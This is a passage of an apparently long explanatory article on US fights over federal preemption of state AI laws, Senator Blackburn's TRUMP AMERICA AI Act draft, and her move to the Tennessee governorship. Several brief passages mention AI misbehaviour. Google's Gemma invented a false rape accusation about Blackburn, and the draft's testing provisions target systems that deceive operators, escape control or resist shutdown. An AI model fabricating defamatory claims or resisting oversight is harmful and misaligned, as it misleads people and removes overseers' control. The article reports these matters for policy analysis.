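Tennessee's better answer was that the compromise also referred to what was needed to "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes" of a state law, so a court could have weighed the burden on AI against the law's purpose. No law against voice cloning can work without burdening voice-cloning software, so on this reading the ELVIS Act would have survived. If the court had compared the burden on AI with the burden on other technology, the act would probably have failed. "Disproportionate" can mean either, so Blackburn would have been relying on judges to choose the meaning she wanted.

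Children's laws varied more in how exposed they were to the moratorium. A ban on sexual images of children that treats photographs and generated images alike would have been fairly easy to defend. A law that stops platforms from using recommendation algorithms on under-16s would have been in more danger, because it regulates the algorithm itself. More than 130 organisations said in a joint statement that many recent children's laws "burden AI systems by design", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

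The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, arguing that the earlier text already exempted general laws and that the compromise only made this clearer by naming a few examples. It rejected the idea that the burden condition was a loophole for companies, and predicted instead that states would stretch the exemption for general laws to regulate AI "without calling it such". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, also thought the new wording better protected the laws Blackburn cared about.

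R Street was right that states would have looked for ways around the pause, but it did not address the comma or explain how a court should measure the burden. Its defence also made Blackburn's bargain look poor. If laws on likeness and children's safety were already safe, as Cruz had insisted about the ELVIS Act the day before the deal, she had shortened the pause by five years and given companies a new ground for challenging those laws.

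### 30 June and the vote

Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, reached the same conclusion by Monday morning. At 8am he called Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and asked for the first hour of Bannon's show to attack the compromise. Davis called the compromise "actually worse than the original", Nguyen reported in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* for The Verge. Davis said 3,000 people contacted senators' offices 9,000 times that day. Bannon spoke to Blackburn after the segment and, by his account, promised her his audience's support and told her she did not have to compromise.

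The same day, Cantwell and Edward Markey filed an amendment to delete the provision. Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids". Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and the Songwriters of North America also opposed it. Their opposition was awkward for Blackburn because she had negotiated the carve-outs to protect children and creators.

By about 2pm lobbyists had heard that Blackburn might offer her own amendment to strike the clause. Bannon announced at around 6pm that she had changed her mind, and she confirmed it at about 8pm. She said in a statement that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies go on exploiting children, creators and conservatives. Her office told Axios (2025) that she now wanted the provision out of the bill altogether. About an hour later she filed an amendment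 to remove it, with Cantwell as a co-sponsor.

It is unclear how much Bannon and Davis influenced her. Republican staffers and lobbyists credited them, and Bannon knew her decision two hours before she made it public. But much of Nguyen's account comes from the two men, who had an interest in claiming credit, and Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. The objections from children's and songwriters' groups fit the reason she gave, but they do not explain why she had welcomed the text a day earlier, when it already included the burden condition.

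Trump could have saved the deal by endorsing it publicly. His AI adviser, David Sacks, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, supported the moratorium, and Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement". But Trump made no statement that night. Davis said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

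In her floor speech, Blackburn repeated the argument she had made in May. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said, as reported by Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She added that the states had passed the laws that Congress had not. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had kept to it. He withdrew it and blamed its defeat on opponents including China, Newsom and "radical left-wing groups", according to Brown and O'Brien (2025) in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. They noted that he did not mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed the moratorium.

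The Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment 99 to 1 at around 4:30am on 1 July. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against the amendment.

The margin greatly overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz, who had written the Senate's version of the pause, urged his colleagues to remove it and voted to do so. By Nguyen's unofficial count, the amendment had 50 votes once Blackburn, Hawley and Paul joined the Democrats, and a tie would have defeated it. Susan Collins of Maine provided the 51st vote. After that, senators who favoured a pause could not save it by voting no. Because the compromise had been withdrawn, a no vote would only have put them on record as supporting the unpopular ten-year version. Firm opposition was therefore probably somewhat above half the Senate, almost all of it Democratic.

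The amendment only removed the moratorium from the budget bill; senators did not vote on whether federal law should ever override state AI laws. Both of its lead sponsors wanted a national framework, and Blackburn called for "federally preemptive legislation" in her withdrawal statement. Trump signed the budget bill on 4 July without the moratorium, and Brett Guthrie, whose House committee wrote the original ban, said he would keep working towards preemption, according to Inside Privacy.

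## The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act and federal override of state laws

President Trump returned to the state AI laws on 11 December 2025 with an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over them, threatened to withhold some of the states' broadband money, and told White House officials to propose a federal law to replace the state laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. Most states carried on, and six months later Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found them legislating on children's use of chatbots, AI in the workplace and developers' precautions against catastrophe.

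On 19 December 2025, Blackburn published an outline of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would turn the order's call for a single national rulebook into legislation. In *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from her Senate office, she praised Trump for asking Congress for federal standards "instead of pushing AI amnesty", her name for a moratorium. Her office released the full text on 18 March 2026 as a 291-page discussion draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reports that she had worked on it with the White House and expected more negotiation.

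The draft combines KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and several other senators' bills. Blackburn presents it as protection for children, creators, conservatives and communities.

### Children: duties, lawsuits and Section 230

Every chatbot developer would owe its users a duty of care, which would require it to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harms that its chatbot helped cause. Unlike KOSA's duty, which protects minors from a fixed list of harms, this one covers users of any age and has no list, so much would depend on the minimum safeguards that the FTC would have to set. State attorneys general are also supposed to be able to sue, but the clause allowing this refers to violations by a "covered platform", a term that this part of the draft never defines and that presumably means chatbot developers.

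Another part would ban under-18s from using AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. To enforce the ban, companies would have to check the age of every chatbot user with a government ID or another reliable method. They would also have to freeze existing accounts until the users passed the check.

The draft would also let people sue AI developers in federal court under rules like those for defective cars. If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal 15-year-old to hurt himself, his parents could argue that the developer designed it carelessly, which usually means pointing to a reasonable alternative, such as a chatbot that stops and gives a crisis line's number. They could also argue that the developer failed to warn of the risk, which the draft presumes is not obvious to a minor. Or, if they showed that the chatbot was defective and unreasonably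 dangerous, the developer would owe damages even if it had taken every possible care. Terms of service could not waive these rights. A company that only licensed the chatbot would usually not be liable unless it had substantially modified or deliberately misused it.

The act would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. The December outline would only have narrowed it, mainly by removing protection from platforms that purposefully solicit criminal content. Repeal would matter more for social media, where platforms could face claims such as defamation over users' posts, than for chatbots, whose makers may not have Section 230 protection for text their own products generate. Before Congress passed Section 230, one New York court held a service responsible for users' posts partly because it moderated them. If courts took that view again, a platform could protect itself by removing anything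 doubtful or by not moderating at all. Neither would suit Blackburn, because removing anything doubtful would take down more lawful conservative speech, and not moderating would leave more harmful material in front of children.

### Creators: training without permission

Fair use is the doctrine in US copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. Judges decide case by case whether it covers AI training. The draft would settle the question in favour of copyright owners by stating that copying or processing their works without permission to train or develop AI "shall not constitute fair use". It makes no exception for research, so a university linguist who trained a model on recent novels to study dialect would lose the defence, as would a company like OpenAI.

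The rule would also apply to models trained on other models. If a start-up trained a small model on a large model's answers, the law would treat the small model as containing the copyrighted works used to train the large one. The start-up could rebut this only with clear and convincing evidence that it had used only authorised material, or that its model neither contained nor could reproduce any protected expression. It would struggle to prove the first without the larger company's training records.

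The bill would help copyright owners find out what developers had used to train their AI models. A songwriter, for example, could get a subpoena from a court clerk by swearing that she believed in good faith that a company had trained on her songs. If the company ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that it had copied the songs unless it showed otherwise.

### Conservatives: the Gemma complaint and bias audits

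Blackburn's best-known example of AI bias is an answer about her from Google's Gemma, a model that developers can download. In October 2025 she complained that Gemma had answered a question about whether she had ever been accused of rape with an invented story involving a state trooper and a 1987 campaign for the state senate. She first ran for the state senate in 1998. She wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling the answer defamation and part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Google replied that it had built Gemma for developers and never meant consumers to ask it factual questions. It withdrew the model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but still let developers use it in their own software.

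The story was false and damaging, but it is weak evidence of political bias, because language models invent facts about people of all parties. To test for bias properly, researchers would ask Gemma the same question about many politicians and compare how often it made up accusations against Republicans and Democrats.

To address bias, the draft would require annual independent audits for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation, with the results going to the FTC. The audits would apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing, so they might never have covered Gemma. The draft also doesn't explicitly require companies to correct any bias that an audit finds. The product liability rules fit Blackburn's complaint better because they count reputational injury as a harm and would have given her a way to sue Google.

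A separate provision would write into law an earlier Trump order against "woke AI" by barring federal agencies from buying language models that were not developed to be truthful, nonpartisan and ideologically neutral.

### Communities: jobs, electricity and loss of control

Listed companies and federal agencies would have to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled for that reason. A violation could cost up to $1 million, and anyone could sue to enforce the rule. Employers would decide which layoffs to attribute to AI, which weakens the requirement.

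The Energy Department would seek agreements with owners of data centres that draw at least 20 megawatts, in which the owners promised to pay for the new power and grid upgrades they needed. A company that refused could lose federal loans, grants and tax incentives. The March text does not mention water and is softer than the December outline, which would have made operators pay the full cost of their energy and water infrastructure.

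The Energy Department would also test advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would look for signs that a system could deceive its operators, escape their control or help a foreign adversary build weapons. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a system until they had complied. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

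Developers would have to take part in the testing, but their systems would not have to pass, so a company could release a model even if the department reported that it had resisted being shut down. The tests would mainly inform a plan for permanent regulation, due within 360 days. The department would also have to propose options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The bill's definition of loss of control includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which is broad enough to cover many ordinary software faults.

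### Which state laws would fall

The draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would override very few state laws. It has no general clause replacing state AI law, and it drops the broadest override in *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, the outline from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. *Federal TRUMP AMERICA AI Act aspires to unify U.S. tech strategy*, a news report on the draft, nevertheless described it as a bid to "dismantle" the patchwork of state laws.

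| State law | December 2025 outline | March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk from frontier AI | Overridden | No override |
| Digital replicas | "Largely" overridden | Existing laws survive; later ones on songs, films and other expressive works mostly fall |
| Children's online safety | No stated override | Stronger state laws survive |
| Chatbots | No stated override | Laws at least as protective as the federal rules survive |
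| Liability for AI products | No stated override | Overridden only where it conflicts with the act |
| General laws, including common law | Survive | Survive |

Tennessee's ELVIS Act would survive, because the draft preserves state laws on digital replicas that exist on the day before the federal act is enacted. That cut-off is later than the January 2025 date in the NO FAKES text that the Judiciary Committee later approved, and would give other states time to pass similar laws. Some state laws passed after the cut-off might also survive, because the draft's closing provisions protect "any generally applicable law" notwithstanding anything else in the act. A state could argue that a law against all voice imitation, by humans or computers, fits that description.

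State frontier-AI laws would survive too. California's 2025 law makes large developers of the most capable models publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents. The outline would have created similar federal duties and overridden the state ones, but the March draft does neither. A court could still set aside part of California's law if a company could not obey both state and federal law, for example because the Energy Department had classified test results that California required it to publish. Such conflicts are likely to be rare because California lets companies redact information to protect national security.

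Most of the state laws that the act would preempt would be weaker than the federal rules. If a state allowed 16-year-olds to use AI companions with a parent's consent, companies would have to follow the federal ban instead. Ending Section 230 would open platforms to more claims under state law and remove the doubt about whether a singer can sue a platform under the ELVIS Act. The draft could well leave states with more power over technology companies than they have now. The March version of *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, has one line on preemption, which is about the general laws that the act would leave in place.

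### The White House framework

On 20 March, two days after Blackburn released the draft, the White House published its own legislative proposals. The law firm Latham & Watkins called them a non-binding "wish list" with a light-touch approach and no new federal regulators. The White House wanted Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, but Blackburn's draft would not stop them. Her office claimed in April that the draft met the White House framework's six objectives. Baker Donelson's *Emerging federal AI policy* counted seven, including preemption of state laws, which her office's list left out.

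The sharpest disagreement was over copyright. The administration believes that training on copyrighted works is lawful, but its framework would leave the question to the courts. Blackburn's draft would instead settle the question by declaring such training unlawful, a position that Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* called "notably aggressive". The framework also suggested letting rights holders "collectively negotiate compensation from AI providers", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Blackburn's December outline included a similar scheme, but she left it out of the March text. Both sides supported a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas.

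### Supporters and critics

Blackburn's office collected endorsements in *What They Are Saying* (2026). Music and publishing groups liked the copyright rule most. David Israelite of the National Music Publishers' Association said it would protect songwriters from "fake fair use arguments". Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, which is concerned with superintelligence, praised the Energy Department's testing. Maurine Molak, who co-founded the parents' group ParentsSOS after losing her son, said that combining KOSA with safeguards on AI would be "a game changer". No major AI developer was on the list. Some support was guarded. The Alliance for Secure AI called parts of the draft "a strong starting point for bipartisan negotiation", and the Motion Picture Association thanked Blackburn without endorsing the text.

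The developers were absent because they wanted preemption to give them one set of rules, and this draft would add federal duties while leaving most state ones in place. Amy Bos of the trade group NetChoice later made a similar complaint about NO FAKES, saying it failed to deliver "the uniform national standard its sponsors promised" (Mollenkamp, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*).

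Some critics on the right thought the draft gave the federal government too much control. The New American's *Trump, Blackburn Push to Federalize AI Control* criticised it for "identity-gated access, continuous monitoring, traceable content, and federally managed AI development". The charge about access is fair, since adults would have to prove their age to use a chatbot. The charge about monitoring is premature, because the draft only asks the Energy Department for proposals to monitor computing hardware. "Federally managed" is an overstatement, because its testing programme could not reject a model.

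### Did Blackburn change her position?

Earlier in 2025, Blackburn defended state laws, arguing that Congress had nothing to replace them with. By December she was blaming "the patchwork of state laws" for holding back innovation, as Cruz had when he argued for the moratorium.

Her allies see her as consistently demanding federal protections before any preemption. In his endorsement, Steve Bannon went directly from her defeat of the moratorium to her plan for "an enforceable federal standard". Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) likewise described her as a critic of limiting state regulation "without a federal law". The March draft strongly supports this reading because it contains the protections she had asked for and overrides little state law.

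Opponents of central control think Blackburn now supports it. The New American portrays her and Trump as partners in taking power from the states. Her language supports this view more than her draft does. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from her office, calls for "one federal rulebook", but under the draft a company in California would still have had to follow at least two. Stronger evidence that she had changed her position came that summer.

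### The smaller package

By June Blackburn was negotiating a much smaller package with the White House. Citing Axios, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the package would block state AI regulation for three years in exchange for KOSA, NO FAKES and age verification. Blackburn's spokesperson described a narrower preemption to Mollenkamp, one that would cover some AI and child safety laws and be limited to particular subjects. Neither account mentioned the copyright rule, product liability or testing for loss of control.

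Under the narrower of the two accounts, Congress would replace state laws on children and likeness with federal ones, which is close to what Blackburn had always asked for. A general three-year block would also suspend California's frontier-AI law with no federal rule on catastrophic risk to replace it, which is what she had objected to in 2025. Even the narrower version would be a retreat from her position in March, when she would have let states pass stronger protections for children.

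In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had also released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, dozens of AI bills were before Congress, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

Cruz told Trump at an Oval Office meeting that summer that Blackburn's package had no realistic path through the Senate, Raw Story reported, citing Politico. Cruz was not neutral, since Blackburn had defeated his moratorium and he had doubts about NO FAKES, but the vote count supported his assessment. The package would have needed 60 votes, so at least seven senators outside the Republican party would have had to accept preemption, and more if Republicans such as Cruz and Mike Lee held out. Wide Democratic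 support for KOSA gave Blackburn something to bargain with, but she had no deal by 30 September, when she tried to pass NO FAKES on its own. By early December, there was no sign that she had formally introduced either the package or the March draft.

### From the Senate to the governorship

Blackburn won the Tennessee governorship in November 2026 and is due to take office in January 2027, when she will be able to sign or veto the state's own AI bills. She will also have to deal directly with data centres, since Elon Musk's xAI runs one of the world's largest in Memphis. Her draft would have pressed xAI to pay for its own power and grid upgrades. She will have less say over electricity prices than most governors, because the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority supplies nearly all of the state's power and regulates what local utilities charge.

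Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Blackburn's co-sponsors could reintroduce KOSA and NO FAKES, but another senator would have to take up the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.
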